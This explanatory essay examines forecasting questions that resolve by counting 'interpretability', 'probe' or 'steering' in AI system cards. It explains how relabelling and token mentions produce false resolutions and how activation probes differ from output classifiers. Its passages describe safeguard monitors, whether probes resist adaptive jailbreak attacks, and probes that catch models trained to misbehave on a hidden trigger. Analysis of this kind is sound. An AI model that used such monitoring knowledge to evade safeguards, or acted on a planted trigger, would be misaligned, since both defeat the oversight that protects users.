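# Relabelling and safetywashing in forecasting questions that count mentions of interpretability

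## What forecasting questions about interpretability ask, and why they count words

A forecasting question asks people to put a probability on something that has not happened yet, under written rules for deciding later whether it did. Platforms such as Metaculus and Manifold publish these questions, collect the probabilities and score them when the outcome is in. Some of the questions concern interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI model, and whether the companies that build AI have begun to use it for safety. An invented example:

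*Will two leading developers' system cards mention interpretability, probes or steering as a safety measure by the end of 2028?*

A system card is the document a developer publishes with a new model, covering the developer's tests, the risks found and the safeguards around the model. The question writer mainly wants to know whether the safety of models in public use has come to rely on their internal workings as well as on preference training, and she uses the words in system cards as a proxy. Preference training is the standard method in which people or other models compare answers and training moves the model towards the preferred ones.

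### Terms from inside the model

A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens and processes them through a stack of layers. Each layer uses the output of the layer below to compute a list of numbers, or vector, for each token. These vectors are the model's activations. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* describes interpretability as the subfield of AI safety that looks inside the black box and explains a system's behaviour in terms people can understand.

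Two tools from that research, activation probes and activation steering, matter for the invented question. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes as input the activations of the monitored model, which is the model that serves the user and that a safeguard watches. A probe might use those activations to score how likely it is that a conversation concerns nerve agents. Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs.

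An output classifier is a separate classifier that reads only the text of the prompt, the response or both, and it can do much the same job as a probe. A user whose request is blocked can't tell which of the two blocked it. Either can be a live safeguard, meaning one that acts on real user traffic rather than in a study, a pre-release test or a silent trial.

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, gives one reason to care which it is. He writes that developers can put filters on a model, but that there are a huge number of ways to trick it into giving forbidden answers, and developers discover each of these "jailbreaks" only by trying. If they could look inside the model, they might be able to block jailbreaks systematically and establish what dangerous knowledge it holds. This is a hope about future tools that his own company is working on, and a single probe that flags one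 kind of request falls far short of it. Still, it explains why a forecaster would want to know when deployed systems start to rely on information from inside the model.

### Terms from forecasting

Resolution criteria are the written conditions that decide the answer to a forecasting question. The resolver is the person, panel or program that applies them and declares the answer. Metaculus' *QUESTION TEMPLATE* also includes an optional fine-print section with further detail for forecasters and resolvers.

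Loose criteria can make a question hard to settle. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives the example "Will Waymo expand to London?", where "expand" could mean that the driverless taxi company issues a press release, gets a testing permit or carries a paying passenger. Those events may be months apart. Ordinary words can be ambiguous even when an author has tried to be specific. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on restaurants selling cultured animal products at a menu price under $100. Near the end of 2021, it was unclear how to settle the bet because nobody had defined "regularly", "sell" or "restaurant", and the dispute went to an arbiter.

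The text matters so much because it determines forecasters' scores. Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract in its FAQ. Its administrators follow the written text whenever they can, and the background section, where an author explains why she is asking, normally has no bearing on the answer. So if our author wrote there that she wanted to know whether developers rely on internals, it normally would not change the resolution.

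The invented question doesn't define "leading", and someone would have to judge whether "as a safety measure" covers, for example, a sentence about probing in a list of research plans. Suppose the author fixes this in the fine print by naming five developers and adding that a card counts if "interpretability", "probe" or "steering" appears at least three times in its chapter on safeguards. She has now written a keyword criterion, which is a resolution criterion met when given words appear, or appear often enough, in given documents.

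### The case for counting

Platform rules encourage question writers to use criteria like this one. In its *Question writing and submission guidelines*, Metaculus asks for tight resolution criteria that leave little room for discretion or later disputes about what happened. It also rejects any question that would take its administrators more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless the question is important enough to justify the effort. An administrator can search a few system cards for three words in that time. Working out from a technical description whether a safeguard reads activations may take longer, and if the description is vague, the administrator may have to ask the developer, who may not reply.

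A question passes the clairvoyance test, which Metaculus credits to the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, if a genuine clairvoyant could look into the future and say definitively whether its criteria came true. Metaculus thinks "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" would struggle, since it is hard to define an AI goal or tell one type from another. "Will AI developers come to rely on interpretability for safety?" has the same weakness, because it doesn't specify how much reliance or for which risks. The keyword criterion passes easily, because a clairvoyant with a copy of the 2028 system cards could count the words, but the count doesn't measure reliance. Metaculus suggests repairing questions that fail the test by writing a series of specific, testable propositions that together address the theme, and a word count could be one of them.

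The obvious alternative to counting words is to let somebody judge. *Systematizing epistemics*, an essay on principles for resolving forecasts, distinguishes front-loading, where an author writes the details into the rules at the start, from back-loading, where the author states general principles and leaves the details to a procedure that settles them as they come up. *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023), a list commissioned by the funder Open Philanthropy, contains a back-loaded question about whether anyone will successfully predict misbehaviour in an AI that cost over $10 million to train, using only interpretability-based methods. The list deliberately under-defines "interpretability method" and leaves a "resolution council" to decide what it means, with the guidance that inspecting neurons and activations would count and running the model to see what it does would not. That guidance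 is closer to what our author cares about than any list of words.

Metaculus appoints Resolution Councils for questions it thinks could be in the top 1% on the platform by impact, so most question writers cannot count on getting one. On Manifold, the creator of a question usually resolves it, and moderators are told to leave a debatable but defensible resolution to the creator's discretion. The creator of one Manifold question, on revenue from mechanistic interpretability (the branch that tries to work out a model's internal mechanisms), said they would decide "subjectively" what belongs to the field. Forecasters then have to predict the creator's judgment as well as the revenue. A question that waits for experts to agree may never resolve. Manifold's *What percentage of mechanistic interpretability is solved for GPT-2?* resolves YES only when there is a general consensus, whatever the year.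 A commenter pointed out that it would otherwise stay open indefinitely, and that its description was about something very different from the percentage in its title.

A keyword criterion looks rather good against that background. It is easy to apply and relies on public documents. The question's author fixes it before anyone forecasts, which matters for a question that stays open until the end of 2028, because Metaculus strongly discourages changes once forecasting has begun. Two people who disagree about the count can search the same file again. Metaculus also warns that a question is biased towards NO if it takes substantial research to show that the event occurred. A criterion that requires proof of how a safeguard works inside a private company has this bias, and a word count has much less of it. A question that uses a word count is also less likely to resolve as Ambiguous, which Metaculus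 uses when the facts are too unclear and which leaves forecasters without a score.

Questions that count publications do get settled. Metaculus' *How many e-prints on AI Safety, Interpretability or Explainability will be published* (2020) counts papers on the preprint server arXiv from 2021 through 2026. The latest estimate is 7,121, and the question is due to resolve on December 31, 2026. Versions covering shorter periods have already resolved. For the six months to mid-June 2021, Metaculus counted 260 papers, against a community forecast of 287. The total for the year to mid-January 2022 was 560, close to the Metaculus median of 583. For the two years to mid-February 2023 it was 1,211. The median forecast for that period was 1,464, and forecasters put the middle half of their probability between 1,184 and 1,763. These questions resolve cleanly and reward good forecasting, but they measure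 only publishing, and 1,211 papers could appear without any developer putting a probe into a product.

A forecasting question can use keywords without letting them decide the answer. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *How we define AI safety* describes how the organisation identifies AI safety research across a large body of articles. Its staff labelled a set of records by hand, then wrote rules, some based on keywords and some on other signs of relevance, and used them to develop a classifier that imitates the staff's judgement. The keywords are evidence of a paper's subject, but people's reading of papers sets the standard. Building such a classifier would be too much work for one forecasting question, but a resolver can still search for the words and then read the sentences around them.

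How much accuracy a question loses by counting words depends on how closely the words track the practice. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* gives the example of elections, where media reports are a fine proxy for who won because the two rarely diverge. A question is misaligned only to the extent that its proxy departs from what the question's writer cares about. The case for keyword criteria therefore rests partly on an empirical claim about system cards. If developers write "probe" when they run activation probes and seldom otherwise, counting the word saves effort and loses little accuracy.

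### The rule against depending on words, and its exception

In its Question Approval Checklist for moderators, Metaculus also asks whether a question's resolution avoids depending on "any individual or group saying particular words or phrases" and, if it does not, whether these are "formal or well-defined terms". Its two examples of poor questions are when the losing candidate in the 2020 US presidential election would concede, and whether any body of the US federal government would conclude that COVID-19 came out of a laboratory in Hubei. Speakers under pressure in such cases tend to choose vague or softened wording, and Metaculus finds that this often leads to a polarising debate and an unsatisfying resolution, however broad the criteria are. It advises question writers to ask about concrete actions or information instead, and to treat it as a warning sign if they cannot.

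Both examples concern people who are reluctant to say something. A developer writing about its own safety work may be under the opposite pressure, because "interpretability", unlike "I concede", sounds reassuring. Either way, when speakers have a stake in the wording, it is weaker evidence of the fact.

"Probe" and "interpretability" fit the exception for formal terms less clearly than "Public Health Emergency of International Concern" does. The World Health Organization declares such an emergency by a set procedure, and when Metaculus asked for the date of the next declaration, the question resolved as July 23, 2022. No organisation declares something to be a probe. The word has a settled technical sense, a small classifier on activations, but it also has everyday senses, and a team that "probes" a model with difficult questions is using ordinary English. "Steering" has the same problem,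 because one can steer a model with written instructions without touching its activations.

The term "interpretability" is used even more loosely. The Federation of American Scientists treats it as part of AI safety, while the Metaculus series on e-prints lists the two side by side. Participants in a Manifold question about understanding the internals of language models by the end of 2026 had to explain to each other that finding meaning inside a model was not enough, and that the finding had to reveal something about semantic representations that was unknown in 2006.

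A question's author can try to qualify for the exception by writing definitions into the fine print. This helps, but the resolver then has to check whether each appearance of "probe" meets the definition, which brings back some of the reading and discretion that the count was supposed to remove. A bare count qualifies for the exception only if developers already use the words in one sense, and establishing that requires looking at how they use them in the cards.

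Another test in the checklist is whether the headline is a stronger or weaker claim than the criteria. The invented question does well on this test because its headline is openly about mentions. If the author retitled it "Will developers adopt interpretability for safety?" but kept the criteria that count mentions, most readers would mistake the resulting probability for a forecast about adoption.

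### Relabelling, token mention and safetywashing

Relabelling means giving an existing method a new name without changing how it works. If a developer has run an output classifier for two years and the next system card introduces it as a "safety probe", the keyword count goes up even though the system hasn't changed. The developer may not intend to raise the count. Two teams may have merged their vocabularies, or an editor may have wanted one short word for every detector in the product. Relabelling can also lower the count, if a developer starts calling its activation probe a "classifier".

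A token mention uses a keyword without reporting that the tool was used. "We continue to invest in interpretability research" is a token mention, even if it is true. A sentence saying that the developer considered steering but decided against it is also a token mention. "Token" here does not refer to the tokens that a model reads.

Safetywashing is presenting work as a greater contribution to safety than it is. It depends on the impression a document gives, so it can happen without a wrong name or an empty mention. A developer could describe a real activation probe accurately and still safetywash by presenting it as a product's main defence when it monitors only a small share of the traffic. Conversely, the developer with the renamed classifier has not safetywashed if they state openly in the card how little the classifier catches.

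The distinction matters to a resolver because relabelling or token mentions in honestly written documents can produce a false YES in a count, meaning the question resolves YES without the intended event. To find the mistake, the resolver has to establish what the safeguard takes as input and whether it is running. Motive matters more to the forecaster, who has to guess how often such wording will turn up by the end of 2028.

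## Telling a probe or a steering method from an ordinary classifier

A resolver who doubts a system card's label for a safeguard can usually identify the safeguard by its input. An output classifier takes text, while an activation probe takes the monitored model's activations. For a steering method, the resolver can check whether it changes the text, the activations, or the model's weights (the numbers set during training).

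### What a probe computes

The simplest probe is linear. For each token, the monitored model computes an activation x at some layer L, typically a list of several thousand numbers. The probe has a weight for each of those numbers, written together as w, and one further number, b. It multiplies every entry of x by its weight, adds up the products and adds b. Engineers call the result a logit. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns the logit into a score between 0 and 1:

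score = σ(w · x + b)

A logit of 2 gives a score of 0.88, and a logit of −2 gives 0.12. Developers run the monitored model, without changing it, on conversations labelled harmful or harmless, and adjust w and b until the probe's scores match the labels.

An output classifier computes

score = g(text)

where g can be anything from a list of banned words to a large language model. Developers can train a probe and an output classifier on the same conversations with the same labels, and both return the same kind of score. The difference is in the brackets.

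A conversation has many tokens, so a probe also needs a rule for combining their scores. A plain average works badly on long texts. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an Anthropic research post by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, also tests a running average. At each token, the new value is half the token's score plus half the previous value, and the probe returns the highest value. Two consecutive tokens with a score of 1 raise the running average to at least 0.75, however long the text is. In a plain average over 1,000 tokens, they would contribute 0.002. Other probes put a small neural network between the activation and the score, or learn which tokens should count most. All of them take activations as input, so a resolver has no reason to require the word "linear".

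### Why "uses activations" is too weak a test

Suppose the author of the invented question writes that a safeguard counts if it "uses model activations". Most modern text classifiers would qualify. When developers fine-tune a language model to classify text (that is, train an existing model further for that job), the classifier model processes the conversation through its own layers and ends with an activation x′ at its last layer. A common design then applies a linear map and a sigmoid:

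g(text) = σ(w′ · x′ + b′)

This is the probe's formula with dashes added. Having the classifier answer in words makes little difference. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained their text classifiers to complete a fixed instruction with "harmful" or "not". A language model typically scores each possible next word by multiplying its last-layer activation by a vector for that word. If u and v are the vectors for "harmful" and "not", and only those two words are considered, the probability of "harmful" is σ((u − v) · x′), which again uses a linear map on activations. A developer could truthfully write that an ordinary text classifier "applies a linear layer to internal activations", and the loose criterion would produce a false YES.

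The probe and the text classifier use activations from different models. In the probe, x comes from the model that is answering the user, while in the text classifier, x′ comes from a second model that processed the conversation only to judge it.

Checking which model the activations belong to isn't quite enough, because a developer can use one model in two roles. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compares probes for detecting misuse of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with alternatives that include a separate call to Gemini 2.5 Flash itself that instructs it to detect harmful requests. That call uses the same weights, but it receives only text from the user's conversation, so it is a text classifier.

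A safeguard is an activation probe if it takes the monitored model's activations as input and those activations come from the pass that serves the user. A pass is one run of the computation through the model's layers.

When a description is vague, the amount of computation a safeguard adds is a useful clue. A probe adds almost none, because it reads activations the monitored model has already computed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a linear probe on every layer of the open model Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate classifier would need roughly 8 billion, about 20,000 times as many. A safeguard is probably a probe if its developer writes that it adds very little computation because it reuses the model's own, and probably isn't if the developer writes that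 a smaller model runs alongside. The clue can mislead, since checking for banned words also takes little computation.

A developer might save conversations, run them overnight through a copy of the model and apply a probe to the copy's activations. This system fails the test because the probe could not stop a response that the user had already received, even though the activations would be nearly the same as those from the original pass. Its builders would certainly still call it probing. A question author who wants to count such a system has to say so in the question.

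### Steering the activations or steering by prompt

Steering changes the activations instead of measuring them. While the monitored model runs, the developer's code takes the activation h at some layer and makes the replacement

h → h + αv

Here v is a list of numbers, the same length as h, that the developer associates with some behaviour. A common way to get v is to average the activations over texts that show the behaviour and subtract the average over texts that don't. The number α sets the strength of the change, and a negative α pushes the model away from the behaviour. Every later layer then computes from the altered activation, so the model's output shifts even though the prompt and weights are the same.

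Developers also talk of steering a model by prompt, for example by adding "answer cautiously" to the user's request. Any change in the text changes the activations, so "affects activations" is as loose a test for steering as "uses activations" is for probes. The resolver needs to know whether anything overwrites the activations between one layer and the next.

In its original system card for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic described safeguards meant to stop people from using the model to develop rival frontier models. The safeguards would limit the model's effectiveness "through methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning", as quoted by the blogger Willison (2026). Prompt modification changes the text, and parameter-efficient fine-tuning changes or adds a small number of weights. Only the steering vectors are activation steering,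 and the words "such as" and "or" leave open whether one was ever applied to a real user's request.

Anthropic soon replaced this passage. The safeguards it described would have been invisible to users, and critics objected. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it would make them visible, and thezvi notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the original wording was undone within 48 hours. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 records the replacement on June 11, with flagged requests now going to an Opus model, another Anthropic model. A resolver who opened the card on June 10 would have found steering vectors in the description of a safeguard, but two days later would have found a classifier and a substitute model.

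Steering can be hard to distinguish from changing a model's weights. If a developer adds the same steering vector αv at every token for every user, the result is identical to storing αv as an extra constant in the weights, and nobody outside the company could tell which it had done. Steering that switches on only for certain requests is easier to recognise as a separate safeguard.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++

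In January 2026 Anthropic and Google DeepMind each published a paper about probes meant for their products. Anthropic's system blocks requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the company's earlier system, Constitutional Classifiers, one language model checked prompts and another checked responses. Anthropic trained both on artificial conversations generated from a written set of rules. Both models read only text, so they were output classifiers. According to *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's public summary of the new work, they added 23.7% to computing costs.

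Cunningham, Wei and colleagues first replaced the pair with one classifier that takes the prompt and response together as input. They then put a smaller text classifier in front of it, so that only suspicious exchanges reached the larger one. None of these classifiers uses the monitored model's internals. They then added the probe as a first stage that takes even less compute.

The researchers developed the probe on Claude Sonnet 4, joining the activations from all of the model's layers into one long vector x. Training such a probe is hard because each label describes a whole exchange, while the probe has to score every token of the response. An exchange that ends badly may begin harmlessly, and a naive training rule would penalise the probe for scoring that beginning as harmless. To handle this, they averaged the logits over a sliding window of 16 tokens, so that one odd token could not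 determine the result for a whole exchange. They also weighted each position in proportion to e raised to its averaged logit. A position with an averaged logit of 3 then counts about 400 times as much as one with −3, so the harmless beginning hardly matters.

They tested the probe on roughly 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to get weapons information out of a model. They set each classifier's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary chats. About 1.4% of the attempts got past the all-layer probe, and probes on fewer layers consistently did worse. The all-layer probe did better than the smaller of two text classifiers and almost matched the larger, which Anthropic had fine-tuned from its small model Claude Haiku 4.5. It also flagged more benign scientific requests.

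The production version guards a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and uses that model's activations. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues do not state which layers it uses. Assuming that it uses all of them would not satisfy a question that requires disclosed layers, even though using all layers worked best in the research.

The production probe screens every exchange. If its score stays below a threshold, the response goes ahead without any other classifier in the system seeing it. Otherwise the exchange goes to a text classifier fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5, and the system combines the two logits:

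final logit = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

This formula applies only to escalated exchanges. If the probe gives a logit of 1 and the text classifier gives −2, the final logit is −0.35 and the final score is about 0.41, so the text classifier has moved an exchange the probe rated as suspicious towards harmless. On the paper's figures, the probe alone cleared about 94.5% of traffic and never blocked anything without the text classifier, so its 55% weight is not its share of the decisions.

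Those figures come from a shadow deployment that ran from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, in which the system processed real traffic and recorded its results but didn't act on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic. The whole system flagged 0.05% of traffic, or fewer than one in a hundred of the escalated exchanges.

The version with a probe was clearly cheaper, at about an eighth of the cost of the version with two text classifiers. The evidence that it is more secure is weaker. Hired testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours, compared with five in 569,000 attempts on the older version without a probe. At the older version's rate, we would expect between one and two in the new test, so finding one is little evidence that the probe improved security.

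It is unclear whether the system was live. A shadow deployment is a silent trial, so it is not a live safeguard. Yet Cunningham, Wei and colleagues also write that the system "is used to guard" Sonnet 4.5, and they say in an appendix that the refusal rates for the compared systems come from the first week after deployment. Anthropic's public summary describes the month simply as deployment and gives 0.05% as a refusal rate. Neither document gives a date for a switch from silent trial to live use on that model.

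The abstract that the machine-learning conference ICLR lists for *Constitutional Classifiers++* also describes a "production-grade" system, but with a refusal rate of 0.036% and a 5.4-fold saving. Those figures match the version with two text classifiers and no probe, and the abstract mentions probes only as something the researchers went on to explore. A resolver who relied on that abstract would wrongly conclude that the production system uses only text classifiers.

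By June 2026 the design was in use. In the Fable 5 system card, Anthropic describes a safeguard against harmful cyber requests in which a probe on "Claude's internal activations" screens all traffic. The probe passes suspicious exchanges to a separate language-model classifier, and the final decision uses both results. On most interfaces, Claude Opus 4.8 answers flagged requests instead. The safeguard passes the test if "Claude" means the model serving the user, which is the natural reading. It covers a different kind of misuse and a different model from the January paper, and the description doesn't specify which layers the probe uses. Anthropic later published a longer account of what these cyber safeguards block, but it called them "safety classifiers" and mentioned neither a probe nor activations. A resolver couldn't apply the test from that account alone and would need the system card.

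### Google DeepMind's Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes cover only the prompt and take activations from one layer, which the researchers describe as "a layer from the middle of the model". That description applies to their experiments and doesn't give the layer's number, but it is more than Anthropic disclosed about its production probe.

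The main difficulty was prompt length. The researchers wanted a probe that worked on long prompts but could be trained on short ones, because training on prompts of up to a million tokens cost 22 times as much. A linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99% of the harmful requests in the long-prompt test. The probe they selected for further experiments missed 3%. It divides the text into windows of ten tokens, computes a weighted average within each and takes the highest average.

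They compared the probes with three Gemini models acting as text classifiers. They scored both by a weighted error rate that treats a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack, because attacks are rare by comparison.

| Classifier | Input | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | Text | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | Text | 2.21% |
| Selected probe | Activations of the monitored model | 2.64% |
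| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | Text | 3.71% |
| Linear probe, plain average | Activations of the monitored model | 6.18% |

In Kramár and colleagues' results, a variant of the selected probe has an error of 2.50%, which is worse than Flash and Pro, although they write at one point that it outperforms all the language models. The results are consistent with their more cautious statement that the best probes perform comparably to Flash and Pro at a fraction of the cost. A single error figure also doesn't show how much performance varies by type of attack. The selected probe missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation, about twice as many as Flash missed, but it missed only half as many as Flash of the attacks in long prompts.

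They also tried combining the probe with Flash. A low probe score clears the request, a high one flags it, and requests with scores in between go to Flash for classification. When Flash handled about 8% of requests, the combination had a lower error than either part alone, although the error bars are wide. The probe in this setup can flag a request by itself, which Anthropic's production probe cannot do.

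Kramár and colleagues state that their findings "informed" the successful launch of probes against misuse in the versions of Gemini that serve users, so Google reports that it has live probes. But "informed" doesn't establish that the live probe is the selected one or that it uses a middle layer, and the main account of the experiments does not specify the live system. Anthropic's January paper describes a system in detail, but it is unclear whether that system is live. A resolver would have had trouble using either paper alone to settle a question that asks for both a described mechanism and live use.

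### Hard cases

Most safeguards are easy to sort once the input is known. The table applies the test to some that are not.

| System | What goes in | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Linear head on the last layer of a separate classifier model | Text, which the second model turns into its own activations | Output classifier |
| Linear head on the last layer of the monitored model | Activations from the pass that serves the user | Activation probe |
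| Retrained last layers that branch off the monitored model | Activations from the layers that both share, plus an added instruction | Passes at the branching point, but the question should say so |
| Ensemble of a probe and a text classifier | Activations and text | Contains an activation probe |
| Chain-of-thought monitor | Reasoning that the model writes out before its answer | Text classifier |
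| Classifier on sparse-autoencoder features | Activations of the monitored model, rewritten as features | Activation probe, if the activations come from the serving pass |
| Steering by prompt | Added or altered text | Not activation steering |

A "head" is a small final layer that turns an activation into an answer. "Linear head on the last layer" could describe either of the top two rows, so the resolver can't tell which one applies without knowing which model the head is attached to.

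Retrained last layers are the hardest case to classify. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues copied the final layer of a large Claude model and retrained the copy to recognise requests about biological weapons. The resulting classifier shared all its lower layers with the model that serves the user. It performed about as well as a separate text classifier that cost a quarter as much to run as the large model. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers instead of one did not clearly improve it. The researchers did not test the design against people attacking it directly or claim to have deployed it.

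One could call the retrained layer a large probe, because it takes the monitored model's activations at the point where it branches off, or a second model that shares most of its layers with the monitored model. The method adds an instruction at the end of the prompt asking whether the content is harmful, and the shared layers have to process those extra tokens, which the user's answer doesn't need. The simplest rule is to count any classifier that takes activations from the serving pass, whatever it computes afterwards. This rule includes retrained layers, and an author who wants to exclude them can limit how much further processing is allowed.

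Ensembles raise a different problem. The Anthropic system combines a probe with an output classifier, so people could dispute the answer to "Is the safeguard a probe?", while the answer to "Does any part of the safeguard read activations?" is clearly yes. A question writer who wants to know how much the probe contributes could ask what share of traffic it clears or blocks alone, which is more informative than its weight in a formula.

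A chain of thought is the working that many models write before they answer. Users may never see it, and people sometimes describe it as the model's internal reasoning, but it consists of tokens. A monitor that reads it is therefore reading text the model generated, as is one that reads the answer. Anthropic's Fable 5 card likewise puts chain-of-thought monitorability in a different part of the alignment assessment from "White-box analyses of model internals".

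A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Researchers call these entries features and can often describe one plainly, such as "mentions of toxins". Cunningham, Wei and colleagues note that other researchers have built classifiers on such features. The rewriting adds a step between the activation and the score, but the activation still comes from the same model. The added step does matter for a dispute that the test doesn't settle.

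### Is a probe interpretability?

Someone could accept every row of the table and still deny that a probe shows that developers have adopted interpretability, because a probe is a classifier. In earlier research on models with planted hidden goals, Anthropic defined its probes as "linear classifiers" on activations. Developers train a probe on labelled examples, as they would train a spam filter, and it outputs a score. The score doesn't explain why the model responds as it does, and developers can use the probe without knowing what any entry of w stands for.

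Constitutional Classifiers++ strengthens this objection. The researchers trained the probe to match scores from a text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4, in effect teaching it to imitate an output classifier using less compute. (Labels taken directly from the artificial training data worked about as well.) Saving compute is also the main reason both companies give for using probes, so a developer could adopt one for the same reason it adopts faster chips, without having learned anything about its model. The Federation of American Scientists' description of interpretability includes both looking inside a model and explaining its behaviour in terms people can understand, and a probe does only the first.

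The reply is that the invented question was meant to find out whether safety has come to rely on models' internal workings, and a system in which a probe alone clears most of the traffic does rely on them. *AI safety forecasting questions* also counts inspecting activations as an interpretability method and does not require an explanation. The developers see it this way too. Anthropic describes its probes as building on its interpretability research, and Kramár and colleagues list interpretability among their paper's keywords.

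There is also some evidence that activations give a classifier information it would not get from text. When Cunningham, Wei and colleagues ranked attempted attacks by score, the two text classifiers' rankings agreed more closely than those of the probe and the larger text classifier. Combining the probe with the larger text classifier also worked better than combining the two text classifiers. However, the researchers chose the mixing weights on the same data they used for the test, which somewhat inflates the results for every combination.

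Anthropic's researchers trained models to behave badly when a hidden trigger appeared. They then built probes from generic pairs of sentences in which the model is asked whether it is doing something dangerous and answers yes or no. Although the pairs contained no information about the trigger or the bad behaviour, the probes predicted when a model would misbehave, scoring above 99% on a measure where guessing gives 50%. A text classifier built without information about the trigger would have had little basis for that prediction. But the researchers had given these models a hidden goal, and it is uncertain how much of the result applies to goals that nobody planted.

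Anthropic also argues that probes are harder to fool, because an attacker can manipulate a model's output more easily than its internal representations. But in earlier Anthropic work, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warned that probes might be less robust under direct attack, partly because they are built into the model being attacked. Kramár and colleagues found that their methods did not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence. The case for counting probes should therefore rest on the fact that they read internal representations, which is easy to establish, rather than on a claim that this makes a model much safer.

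I think both sides are right about the systems but want to ask different questions. Once Cunningham and colleagues' production probe is live, it should count towards a question about whether developers use information from inside their models, but not towards one about whether they understand their models well enough to explain a behaviour. For the second question, the question writer might require a developer to identify an internal mechanism, use it to predict what the model will do, and confirm the prediction by altering the mechanism. A classifier on sparse-autoencoder features comes closer to an explanation than the probe does, because its inputs can have meanings that people can check, but a list of meaningful inputs still falls some way short of one.

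The choice changes the forecast a great deal. Anthropic and Google both say they had live probes by June 2026. A question only about whether two leading developers will read activations in a live safeguard by the end of 2028 would therefore be nearly settled already, unless its criteria require disclosures the companies have not made. The question about explanation is much more open, but it would be harder to resolve because someone has to judge whether an explanation is good enough.

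## How a word count gives the wrong answer

A resolver who applies a keyword criterion only has to search the document and count the words. She can do this correctly and still get the wrong result, because she never has to find out what a safeguard takes as input. *Best practices for question writing*, a guide to technical forecasting questions, calls this a spurious resolution, meaning an outcome that satisfies the question as written but misses its intention.

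### Spurious resolutions and trivial pathways

One of the guide's examples is slightly adapted from the Good Judgment Project, which ran forecasting tournaments. The question is whether an incident in the South China Sea will cause the loss of human life by 2018. Several countries claim parts of that sea, so the question's author presumably wanted to know the risk of an armed clash, but the question would also resolve YES if a battleship accidentally ran over a fishing boat. Another example is the question of whether an AI lab will have been nationalised by 2024. If the US government took over Ford for reasons to do with making cars, it would also own an AI lab of sorts, because Ford has a division that researches self-driving.

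Both outcomes fit the text, so a more careful resolver would not have prevented either. The author could have prevented them by adding a few words, but only if she had thought of the fishing boat in advance.

The guide also describes a related fault, the trivial pathway, in which the answer depends mostly on something unrelated to what the question's author wanted to learn. For example, an author who wants to know how fast AI is learning to predict the physics of the video game Angry Birds might ask when an AI without hardcoded knowledge will play it better than people do. But few people seemed interested in the yearly competition, and performance had declined, so a forecaster mainly had to guess whether anyone with enough money and skill would try. Likewise, a forecast of how much practice the best AI player of the game Dota 2 would need in 2020 depended mostly on whether OpenAI would build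 a new one.

A question can resolve correctly even when the forecasts depend on something trivial. If somebody had built a superhuman Angry Birds player, YES would have been correct, but until then forecasters would have been predicting funding. The invented question about system cards has the same problem. It can resolve YES only if developers still publish system cards in 2028 and still include a chapter on safeguards. A forecaster who expects a developer to move the technical detail into a separate report should lower her probability, even if she is certain that the developer will be running probes.

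A spurious resolution becomes a trivial pathway when it is likely enough. If warships hit fishing boats every year, anyone forecasting the South China Sea question is really forecasting shipping accidents. Similarly, if developers often write "probe" without running one, a keyword question about probes mostly measures how developers use the word.

### Routes to a false YES

The invented question's fine print requires three mentions of "interpretability", "probe" or "steering" in a card's chapter on safeguards. A card can meet that requirement in several ways even if no activation probe or steering method is in live use. The sentences in italics are invented.

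**A renamed output classifier.** Suppose a developer writes, "Our safety probe screens every response before the user sees it." If this "probe" reads only text, the developer has relabelled an output classifier. This route reaches the threshold of three mentions most easily, because a chapter about a safeguard has to name it repeatedly. The threshold helps exclude stray remarks but gives almost no protection against relabelling.

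**Another sense of the word.** *Outside experts probed the model with 400 questions about nerve agents.* A search for the letters "probe" returns "probed" but skips "probing", so whether the sentence counts depends on the tense of the verb. If the resolver accepts only whole words, she loses "probed" but also "probes", which she probably wanted. "Steering" has a similar problem. *Steerability has improved, and the model follows instructions more closely.* A search for "steering" skips this sentence, but a resolver who shortens the term to "steer", in order to catch "steered", will pick it up. Even "interpretability" has an innocent meaning: *For ease of interpretability, we report all scores as percentages.*

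People looking at the same photographs can disagree about whether even a simple word like "suit" applies. Legal Sports Report's *Predictions Integrity Questioned As Coinbase CEO Reads Markets* recalls a $200 million market on Polymarket, a platform where people bet on events, that turned into a dispute over whether Ukraine's president had worn a suit. The market flipped repeatedly after votes by holders of a crypto token. "Interpretability" is harder to judge than "suit" because few resolvers have seen an activation probe.

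**Future work or a citation.** A sentence such as *We hope that interpretability will one day let us verify this safeguard directly* is a token mention, and so is the title of someone else's paper in a reference list. *Constitutional Classifiers++* cites two works with "probes" in their titles. A developer that listed both as further reading at the end of its safeguards chapter would need only one more mention to reach the required count.

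A word count includes denials. The sentence *We tested a probe, but the probe flagged too many chemistry students, so this release has no probe* contains three mentions, enough for the whole card to meet the criterion. If the author excluded sentences that contain a negative word, she would also exclude *We could not have released the model without the probe*, which reports what she is looking for.

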